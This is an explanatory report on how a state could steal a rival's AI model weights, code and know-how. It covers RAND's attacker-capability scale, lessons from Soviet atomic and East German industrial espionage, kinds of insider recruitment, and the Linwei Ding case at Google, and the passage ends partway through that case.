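# Espionage against AI programs: how a state could steal a rival's model weights and code

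## What is there to steal in an AI program?

Espionage against AI programs means secretly taking a developer's models, code or know-how, by or for a foreign state. Any state can commit it or be its target. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, those at or near the best capability of their time. Each new one takes a great deal of money, computing time and expert work. A state whose own companies lag behind can fund the same work and wait, or try to take what the leaders have made. It might recruit someone inside a company, receive a researcher who changes sides, break in through computer networks, or copy a model's behaviour by querying it through its public interface.

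The stakes are highest when the thief can use a model before its owner does. A company might train a model far more capable than its rivals' and hold it back, either to test it or to keep it for its own work. Another state could then steal a copy and run it first. This is conceivable because nearly all the expense of a powerful model is in making it, and the finished model is a set of files that can be copied.

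### Training and running a model

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that applies them. A copy of the weights is a copy of the model. Training sets their values. The developer's computers feed the model huge amounts of text, compare its predictions with the actual text, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Using the finished model is called inference. The program takes in a question as tokens (fragments of words, about four for every three words) and uses the weights to produce an answer one token at a time. Inference does not change the weights, so a copy on someone else's machines works as well as the original.

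Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and time on them, but in very different amounts. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in California, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The cost of training the most advanced models has risen since. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, spoke of training costs heading for a billion and then ten billion dollars. Meanwhile, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the inference cost of reaching a given level of performance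 has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

A thief would also save more than the cost of one training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, while outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, compares the two figures. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that direct access to the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more with talent and infrastructure included.

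Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish the size of their weights, so the best public guide is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a very large one in July 2026. The company's own benchmarks placed it close to the leading US systems of that month, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. An article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), gives the download size as about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, which would fit on a portable hard drive.

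Running those files takes substantial equipment, though far less than training does. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. The columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, priced such an installation at about 17 million yuan, somewhat over $2 million, with a power draw of nearly 45 kilowatts. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, thought 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips would be enough, at 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly a million dollars. A state could easily afford either sum, though a hobbyist could not. But that money buys only one installation, and a state that wanted to run a stolen model on a national scale would find it much harder to get enough compute.

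### Weights, code, insights, data and people

The weights are the product of all the spending on a model, which is why RAND's 2024 report concentrated on them. A thief who has them doesn't have to repeat the training, with the compute, data and accumulated techniques it requires. The thief needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, or how the weights fit together, which RAND noted may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

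No one could steal a model's weights by memorizing them, since reciting Kimi K3's at one number a second would take almost 90,000 years. The weights belong on servers, and although many staff use a model every day, few need to read or copy the full files. A developer can therefore have most work with the model go through an interface that passes questions in and answers out. Exfiltration (getting the data out of the place that holds it) is also easier to spot when the data run to terabytes. But a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet at all hours, so a developer cannot easily keep it on an isolated machine.

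Source code, meaning the programs that train, test and run a model, is tiny compared with the weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the internal code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. At some forty characters a line, that is about 20 megabytes, tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. The company blamed a packaging error and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had got out. The weights of its models did not leak either. The leaked code was the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. Some of the product's ability comes from the harness, so a competitor could learn from it, and a thief who took only the weights would lack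 part of what makes the product useful.

The code for training a frontier model is more closely held than a product like Claude Code, which runs on customers' computers, but engineers need it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe AI researchers' code as spread over developers' hard drives, documentation and collaboration tools. A custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many to memorise word for word, but an engineer who helped write it could remember the design.

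Algorithmic insights are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Examples include better ways of cleaning training text, changes to the architecture, and methods of getting more from a finished model at inference. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements, a gain of about threefold each year. A state with a third of its rival's chips that acquired one year of this progress could in theory make up the difference.

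Some insights are large engineering systems and others fit in a sentence, and an insight's value has little connection to how hard it is to carry away. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. At the CFR event, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, and he offered no evidence for his suspicion that thieves "may be succeeding", but his point about size fits the examples in the RAND report.

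Insights spread because they are useful only when people apply them. In an invented but ordinary example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a researcher asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the data, and the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. Anyone who then breaks into one of those employees' accounts has the recipe. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from a model's behaviour, but other insights leave no trace outside the company. Some stay valuable for years, others only for weeks because competitors keep finding the same things independently.

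AI companies already hide knowledge of how to speed up development, even from friendly readers. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted the explanation for the speedup. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited commercial sensitivity.

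Training data are the bulkiest target and probably the least tempting. GPT-4's are rumoured to have exceeded 10 terabytes, and much of such data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, where a rival state could also get it. The data are too large to memorise, but the staff who prepare them need access to large parts of them on the company's storage systems. The method of choosing and cleaning the data is harder to reproduce, and it counts as an insight that may fit on a page.

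The skill of the staff is also a target. Good researchers know things that are never written down, such as which experiments are worth the computing time or what a failing training run looks like in its first hours. An intruder can't download this knowledge, so a state has to get it from a researcher who comes to work for it or agrees to answer its questions. Each researcher can share only what they have worked on.

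### What each haul is good for

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish mainly between weights and insights. Weights give their holder a working capability immediately, with no further research. An insight helps its holder build models, and can be applied to each new generation of them. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A state that stole this technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have greatly improved every language model it trained afterwards.

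Different states would want to steal different things. A state with some chips but few AI engineers would get little from a training recipe except by selling it. One with strong companies and a shortage of chips might prefer the recipe to the model. A stolen model also loses its advantage with age. If the cost of a given performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a model that is exceptional in January will be ordinary some time the following year. A thief who wanted weights for their lead over rivals would have to use them quickly.

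The distinction between using a model and building new ones is less clear than it was in 2024, however. McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, though he found it hard to say exactly how much, and that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The weights of a current frontier model are therefore also a research tool, and a thief with the chips and engineers to use them would gain some ability to build new models as well as the stolen model's capabilities. The size of that gain is very uncertain, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the harm from any particular theft.

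### Who could take it

RAND compares thieves on a five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which the 2024 report introduced and the 2026 report repeats. The figures for each step are upper limits, so an operation belongs to a step if its capability is roughly comparable to the description or lower.

| Step | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some security skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
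| OC2 | Opportunistic work by professionals | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million |
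| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels describe operations, and one state can work at several of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and that they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access who could misuse it. An insider has little money and may know nothing about hacking, but already has the access a gang is trying to gain. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either costs a developer about the same. It also pairs the scale with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers at the OC level of the same number.

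The budgets for these operations are small compared with the cost of training. An OC4 operation has a budget of at most $10 million, which is about an eighth of GPT-4's reported training cost and a twentieth of Gemini Ultra's. The effective cost may be even lower, because a state can reuse its tools, such as a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about), against several targets. But an operation can fail, and its budget does not show how likely that is.

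The evidence is weaker for the top of the scale than for the bottom. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, and they agreed much more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts among them said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which RAND took as a reason to suspect that its estimates are too low.

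Which route makes sense depends largely on the form of the target. RAND's 2024 report listed 38 ways to get at weights, and the 2026 report lists 44 for insights. Six of those are specific to insights, mainly because people can pass an insight on in words. A former employee can describe it, or a stranger can coax it out of someone at a conference. Workshop participants ranked human intelligence, which means recruiting, planting, coercing or sounding out people, as the gravest threat to insights. A rival can also question a model through its public interface and train another model on the outputs. This is called distillation, and it produces an imitation without access to the original files.

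| Target | Routes that suit it | Routes that suit it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Intrusion into the servers that hold them, perhaps with an insider's help | Defectors, who cannot remember them; questioning the model, which yields an imitation at best |
| Source code | Network intrusion; an insider with access to the code; watching for the developer's own publishing mistakes | Questioning the model |
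| Algorithmic insights | Recruited insiders, defectors, new hires and careless talk; intrusion into messages and documents | Questioning the model, except where the technique shows in its behaviour |
| Training data | Collecting or buying the same material openly; network intrusion for the curated part | Anything that relies on memory |
| Skill of the staff | Hiring or defection | Network intrusion |

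## How much did stolen designs help states in the past?

The Soviet theft of American and British atomic secrets in the 1940s is the best-documented attempt by a state to catch up with a rival through espionage. Russian archives have been partly open since the early 1990s, and several physicists who worked from the stolen papers have described how they used them. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. According to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation, the consensus in Washington had been that 1953 was the earliest probable date. How much of that four-year difference was due to espionage is still disputed.

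### Klaus Fuchs and the other atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He took British citizenship and from 1941 worked on the country's atomic bomb project (History of Government blog, *What's the Context?*, 2020). According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a former Soviet economist's study for the US Air Force Academy, Fuchs went to the Soviet embassy in London after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and offered what he knew. He refused money every time his contacts offered it. He thought it intolerable that Britain and the United States were hiding the weapon from a wartime ally.

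In 1943 Fuchs went to the United States to join the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and in August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he worked in the Theoretical Division, where he calculated the energy of an atomic explosion and specialised in implosion, a method in which shaped explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it detonates. He learned the details of the design through this work.

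Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union increasingly specific information over time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, tentatively credits him with two reports that reached Soviet physicists in March 1943. One explained that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium, and the other that such a reactor would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, followed by a fuller one that Ord dates to October. He also reported on an early American meeting about the hydrogen bomb. After the war he headed the theoretical physics group at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and kept passing information to the Soviet Union until 1949.

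In America, Klaus Fuchs gave papers to a courier, Harry Gold, who carried them to Soviet officers working under diplomatic cover. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that security services were watching both the weapons scientists and the Soviet officials, so a meeting between them would have stood out, whereas nobody noticed Gold. Security staff at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but caught no spies there.

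The evidence against Fuchs came years later, from outside the laboratory. Venona, an American and British effort to decipher Soviet intelligence cables, turned up an agent code-named CHARLES and REST, whom investigators identified as Fuchs, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988)*. William Skardon, an interrogator from the British security service MI5, then met him repeatedly on the pretext of discussing his personal life. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes how Skardon confronted him in December 1949. Fuchs denied everything, then partly confessed a month later. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced on 1 March 1950 to the maximum of fourteen years in prison. The Soviet news agency called the prosecutor's account "a gross fabrication" and said that the Soviet government did not know him. Soviet scientists openly acknowledged his contribution only after the Soviet Union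 collapsed.

Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium in October 1944. He used a different courier from Fuchs, so Gold could not testify against him after confessing to the FBI. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done, but it never had enough evidence to charge him. David Greenglass, a machinist who worked on the explosive lenses that focus the implosion, passed on details of them in September 1945. He served nine and a half years in prison, and his testimony helped convict his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, whom the United States executed. Historians did not identify a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

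### How Soviet scientists used the material

The first major atomic intelligence the Soviet Union stole was of almost no use when it arrived. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, supplied the substance of the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that an atomic bomb could be built within a few years. German troops were then advancing on Moscow, and a weapon years away could not stop them. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, also suspected that the intelligence was a trick to make the country waste resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser, according to The Independent.

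Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. It stayed small for the rest of the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, dates the crash programme to the weeks after Hiroshima. By then Soviet intelligence had known for almost four years that a bomb was possible. The explosion, reported in newspapers around the world, removed any doubt.

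Kurchatov had become the main reader of the stolen papers. One batch he reviewed in 1944 ran to about 3,000 pages. He shared parts of it, with permission, with Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, and a handful of others. Everyone else received general instructions and worked out for themselves why a given choice made sense. Many of them learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

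Kurchatov shared Beria's worry about planted material, so his staff tested what they were given. Khariton's group needed many experiments and calculations to establish that Fuchs's description of the bomb was genuine. They then decided to copy it. "Our first atomic bomb was a replica of the American," Khariton told a Russian newspaper in 1992. He and a colleague, Yurii Smirnov, wrote that any other choice would have been irresponsible, because the American bomb was known to work and the country needed one fast. They had personal reasons as well. According to veterans of the project, Beria kept a list of the honours each participant would get if the test succeeded and the punishment each would get if it failed, which for the leading scientists was execution.

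Soviet physicists already had a better design in mind, but they slowed their work on it to build the replica. When they tested their own design in 1951, it weighed about half as much as the replica and was twice as powerful.

Stolen material on the hydrogen bomb misled Soviet physicists. Fuchs had described an early American concept that they called the "tube", and they worked on it until early 1954 before accepting that it was hopeless, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. American physicists had found it unworkable by 1950. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, used an original design by Andrei Sakharov. The stolen reports still had some value, because they had first prompted Soviet interest in the weapon and they mentioned radiation implosion, a principle that proved essential to later designs. Nobody in either country recognized its importance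 at the time.

### How much time did the spies save?

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program fall between one and two years, according to Ord. Richard Rhodes, the historian on whom Ord relies, argued for two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943. Without spies they would have learned of it in August 1945, when the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of much of the Manhattan Project. Shamberg, drawing on Russian publications, estimates that using the American design saved about one year.

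John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, puts the benefit higher. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, he argues that the Soviets avoided every dead end the Americans had hit and finished at a fraction of the cost, time and manpower. He agrees that they would eventually have built a bomb anyway. His manpower claim is hard to reconcile with the Soviet figures Holloway cites, which put more than 600,000 people in the programme in 1951. The American programme employed about a thousandth of the US population at its peak, or somewhat under 150,000 people. The Soviet total comes from two years after the first test and includes miners and construction workers, so the two numbers aren't exactly comparable, but they don't support the claim that the Soviets needed less labour.

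Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that anyone can quantify the saving, because Soviet scientists independently redid all the work. He also thinks the designs were the smaller part of the problem, since most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes. The spies supplied some information about production too, but the Soviets had to work out most of it themselves.

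The participants had reputations at stake. In the 1990s two former intelligence officers, Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, claimed most of the credit for the Soviet bomb. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected this. A year later Khariton and Smirnov endorsed a statement by the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service itself that intelligence had played "a subsidiary part". Scientists had a motive to play down the role of intelligence, but Khariton had also admitted that the first bomb was a copy, which hurt his own reputation, so his account seems more believable than that of the intelligence officers.

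The Soviet timetable supports the view that the supply of materials determined how fast the project moved. In August 1945 the Soviet Union had a good description of the bomb but did not know where it would get the uranium. A Soviet team that included Khariton had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that spring, and Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the first reactor. By that estimate, the captured uranium saved about as much time as Shamberg credits to the stolen design. The experimental reactor started up in December 1946 with 45 tons of uranium and some 400 tons of graphite. The first reactor built to produce plutonium in quantity began working only in June 1948, three years after Fuchs had described the bomb.

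The design work ran late too. A decree of June 1946 called for experimental bombs by September 1947, but the designers missed that date because of unexpected scientific and engineering difficulties. Even if they had met it, they would have had no plutonium for the bombs. Enriched uranium took even longer. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on one of Rhodes's books, the stolen papers included descriptions of American plants that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. But the Soviet plant broke down constantly in 1948, and at first it enriched uranium to only 75 per cent when the bomb needed 94.

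Rhodes's estimate of two years saved may therefore be too high. Early knowledge of the plutonium route could shorten the project only as far as Kurchatov could act on it, and from 1943 to 1945 he had few people and hardly any uranium. He did use the time to design his reactor, so the knowledge still helped. A saving of about a year fits the evidence better, though the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

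Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union had a strong school of nuclear physics before the war. In 1941, working largely from a published British paper, Khariton and another physicist, Yakov Zeldovich, calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rarer and more fissile form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb. Physicists like them could judge and use the stolen reports. In Holloway's view, they could also have proceeded without the reports, though more slowly.

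### Does theft pay in general?

The Soviet Union also copied the aircraft that would carry its bomb. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers, the type that later attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, still neutral in the war with Japan, kept them. Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to reproduce the bomber. The engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, roughly two years after the order, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

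Soviet engineers had three complete B-29s to copy, but they still had to do the industrial work. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose new thicknesses part by part without making the aircraft too heavy or too weak. They used Soviet engines and guns. The result, the Tu-4, was a very good bomber by the standards of the early 1940s. By 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down so many B-29s over Korea that the US Air Force stopped sending them out by day, and the Tu-4 would have been just as vulnerable to American jets.

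Those were both top-priority projects in a command economy, which could assign more people and money to any obstacle. For ordinary industry, the best evidence comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses records of the information those informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. It compares the flow of information to each industrial sector with changes in the gap between West and East German total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If espionage worked, the gap should have narrowed most in the sectors that received the most information.

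Spying narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the flow of information cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their 2017 working paper had put that figure at 10.3 per cent, and the benefit in electronics at 41 per cent. It also calculated a return of more than 500 to 1, with a programme costing €11 million producing €5.8 billion, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020). The cost figure looks far too small to include the engineers who turned the reports into products, so the true return was probably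 much lower.

These gains are large for an intelligence service but modest for a country. The 2017 paper put West German productivity at 3.6 times East German productivity by the end of the Cold War, so the East stood at about 28 per cent of the Western level. Taking away 13.3 per cent of that leaves about 24 per cent. Twenty years of successful theft therefore raised East Germany by around four percentage points and left it far behind the West.

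Glitz and Meyersson also found that a few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and that the benefit was greatest in sectors already close to the West German frontier. The second result fits the Soviet case, since stolen information is most useful to people who could almost do the work without it.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended this idea in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), where they argued that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. A modern fighter has a very large number of parts and programs that affect one another, and a small mistake in any of them can ruin the whole aircraft. Much of the knowledge needed to get them right is in the habits of experienced teams and was never written down, so stolen plans don't contain it. A country also cannot simply transfer skills from its civilian factories,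 as it could a century ago.

The 2019 paper "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two cases. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British ship that had made earlier ones obsolete, because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. China struggled for years to match the American F-22 fighter with its J-20, although US officials say that Chinese hackers took large amounts of data on American aircraft. The Chinese government denies this. The J-20 entered service more than a decade after the F-22, and it flew at first with Russian engines because Chinese companies could not yet make good enough ones.

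Two cases are too few to establish a general claim, and China has since fitted the J-20 with its own engines. The delay also doesn't show that the theft was useless, since China might have taken longer without the data. But the argument explains well why a state can have the plans for a machine and be unable to build it. It is weaker for technologies in which the plans are most of the product.

### From blueprints to weights

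Stealing model weights is closer to stealing a finished bomb than to stealing its design, in that the weights can be used as they are. Soviet physicists had a description of a bomb and Soviet aircraft engineers had three examples of an aircraft, but both groups had to build their own before they could use it. Gilli and Gilli say that the experience needed to do this cannot be stolen from plans. With stolen weights, the rival has already applied that experience in training the model.

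A stolen model would also be much faster to check than stolen bomb designs were. Khariton's group needed extensive experiments to convince themselves that Fuchs's papers were genuine. A thief with the equipment to run the model could test it on difficult questions and know within a day whether it performed as well as the original. A flaw that the owner had deliberately hidden in the weights would be harder to find, so a suspicious government might still hesitate, as Beria did.

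Algorithmic insights and training code are much more like the atomic papers, and the East German results suggest that developers already near the frontier would gain the most from them. An insight stolen too early might even do harm, because a company's internal documents describe ideas that its researchers later abandon. A rival who mistook one for a breakthrough could spend months on a dead end like the "tube".

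A state that stole a model would still need chips to use it widely, so a shortage of chips might limit the thief as a shortage of plutonium limited the Soviet bomb program. The parallel is loose, because the Soviet Union had no uranium industry in 1945, while a state able to steal a frontier model would probably already own many chips.

In 2022, Ord applied the history of atomic espionage to AI. Ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime secrecy. He expected a developer with security as good as Los Alamos's to lose its secrets at a similar rate, leaving rivals only just behind. The developer would then have almost no time to make a powerful system safe before rivals caught up, so he argued that safety research has to go on alongside the system's development. He accepted that the Soviet success may have been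 unusual, since only the Soviets spied so well and they could draw on many communist sympathisers in the West. But he guessed that spying would remain highly effective and very difficult to defend against.

The Soviet Union left the MAUD report unused for about a year, and the bomb was still worth building afterward. A similar delay would do more harm to a state that had stolen an AI model, because models go out of date so quickly.

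## What can an insider take, and what does recruiting one require?

Intelligence services rarely get a source as easily as the Soviet Union got Klaus Fuchs, who volunteered and refused payment. More often a service has to find someone with access, give them a reason to help, and stay in touch without the employer noticing. Staff of an AI company could end up helping a foreign state in at least six ways, which differ in how much work the service must do.

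### Six kinds of insider

For each kind, a service needs some mix of contact, leverage, time and cover (an innocent explanation for its dealings with the person). The times in the table are rough judgements, because services do not publish how long their recruitments take.

| Insider | Contact | Leverage | Time | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | The insider makes it | None; the person already wants to help | Weeks | Only for later meetings |
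| Recruited or paid employee | The service finds and approaches the person | Money, a job, shared beliefs, a grievance | Months or years | A recruiter, investor or academic host |
| Coerced employee | Close enough to learn or create a weakness | Threats, debts, a damaging secret | Months | A friendship, romance or business deal |
| Planted candidate | In place before the hiring | Loyalty from before the job | Years | A real career |
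| Contractor | Through the supplier | Usually money | Months | The supplier's normal business |
| Careless talker | One conversation may do | None | An evening | A fellow researcher |

An intelligence service can't choose who volunteers to spy for it or what access they have, and it must decide whether each offer is genuine. That worry slowed Soviet scientists in the 1940s. It would probably matter less for an AI technique, which a competent company can often test on a small model within days.

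In their RAND report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group payment and persuasion together, citing Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, an American defence analyst whom Cuba recruited for her political views. Plain bribes may work less well on frontier AI researchers, who are already very well paid. A senior post or a company of their own might tempt them more, and an intelligence service could arrange either through a firm that looks ordinary.

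An intelligence service can create the guilty secret it uses to coerce someone. The RAND report describes adversaries who persuade a person to take a small improper step, then tell them it was a serious offence and threaten to report them. They may also threaten the person's family. The report treats seduction separately, and notes that frontier researchers are a small community and often meet at conferences, where an agent could approach them. A coerced employee has the same access as a paid one but a stronger reason to confess, so the service might not keep them for long.

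Planting a candidate is expensive, though RAND rates it highly effective once the person is in place. A state could also use agents it trained long before it chose a target. Research jobs are hard to fill this way because very few people are good enough to get one, and a state with such a person might prefer to have them build models at home. More people could plausibly get jobs in operations or support.

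Contractors get less attention than employees, and the RAND report lists suppliers with access to information as a supply chain problem. But in the main AI theft case so far, the defence said many of the documents were open to more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors, so a contractor with a valid login could have read much of the same material.

Someone can draw information out of an insider through a conversation that seems innocent, at a dinner, at a poster session or in an online chat group. RAND calls this elicitation. An insider who talks carelessly commits no espionage and may never learn that anything happened. Researchers are used to discussing their work, and they don't always know which details their employer regards as secret. The intelligence service still needs an agent who understands the subject well enough to ask a useful question and remember the answer.

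The form of the secret affects what an insider can deliver more than the insider's motive does. Any of the six could pass on an insight, possibly from memory. Stealing code usually means copying files, which leaves traces on company systems. An insider can deliver weights only if the developer's controls let that person read the full files and move them elsewhere. Otherwise, the insider might still help outside hackers by describing how the company stores its models.

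### How much RAND's expert ratings show

RAND ranked human intelligence as the top threat to insights based on the judgments of 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and ten took part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants judged how feasible each route was for attackers at each of the five levels of operational capacity.

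Seven of the 44 routes fall under human intelligence: bribes and persuasion, extortion, seduction, planted candidates, elicitation, former employees, and pressure on a whole organisation, for example by an investor who later demands access. The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit former employees or trick current staff into giving access. Such methods rely mainly on failures by the defender's people or procedures, so the attacker needs little skill.

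These scores are informed opinions about what could happen, not counts of actual thefts. Each expert marked a route as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that most of the panel thought an attack was possible, but the attack could still be rare or usually fail. The experts also rated techniques one at a time, while a real operation would combine several and could fail at any of them.

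Eight of the panel's 20 members specialised in security engineering or security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. The panel was therefore well placed to judge whether an agent could get a researcher to talk, but less well placed to judge how much a rival could do with what the researcher said.

The report's evidence for a route does not always fit that route either. Its example of the risk from former employees is a 2025 indictment of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied the files while he was still employed. Ding has since been tried, partly acquitted and sentenced.

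### Linwei Ding's files

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California in 2010 for a master's degree and worked at two chip design companies before joining Google in 2019. According to The Wire China, whose account draws on the trial, he was a mid-level engineer working on the data centres where Google trains its AI models. His work included clustering, which means connecting thousands of chips to work together on one model.

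Ding's route out of Google began in August 2020, when he started talking to an ordinary recruiter in China over the messaging service WeChat. In 2021 and early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies. One decided he had too little experience in developing graphics processors. Another thought Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere. Then in April 2022 Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, asked for a video call. The two spoke in May, and on 21 May Ding uploaded a first batch of 129 files to his personal cloud account.

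He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, then turned the notes into PDF files, and continued until the spring of 2023. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the prosecution's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors classed 105 of them, about 2,400 pages, as trade secrets.

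According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems based on graphics processors. They also described the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The charges concerned how to build the machines that train a model, not the weights of any model.

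Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. A Google engineer could probably earn that much at home, so the title and the prospect of running something may have mattered more to him. That August Yuan sent him a screenshot mentioning Google's internal website and asked him to tell the company's software group about it. Ding put this off until he returned to China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but the knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

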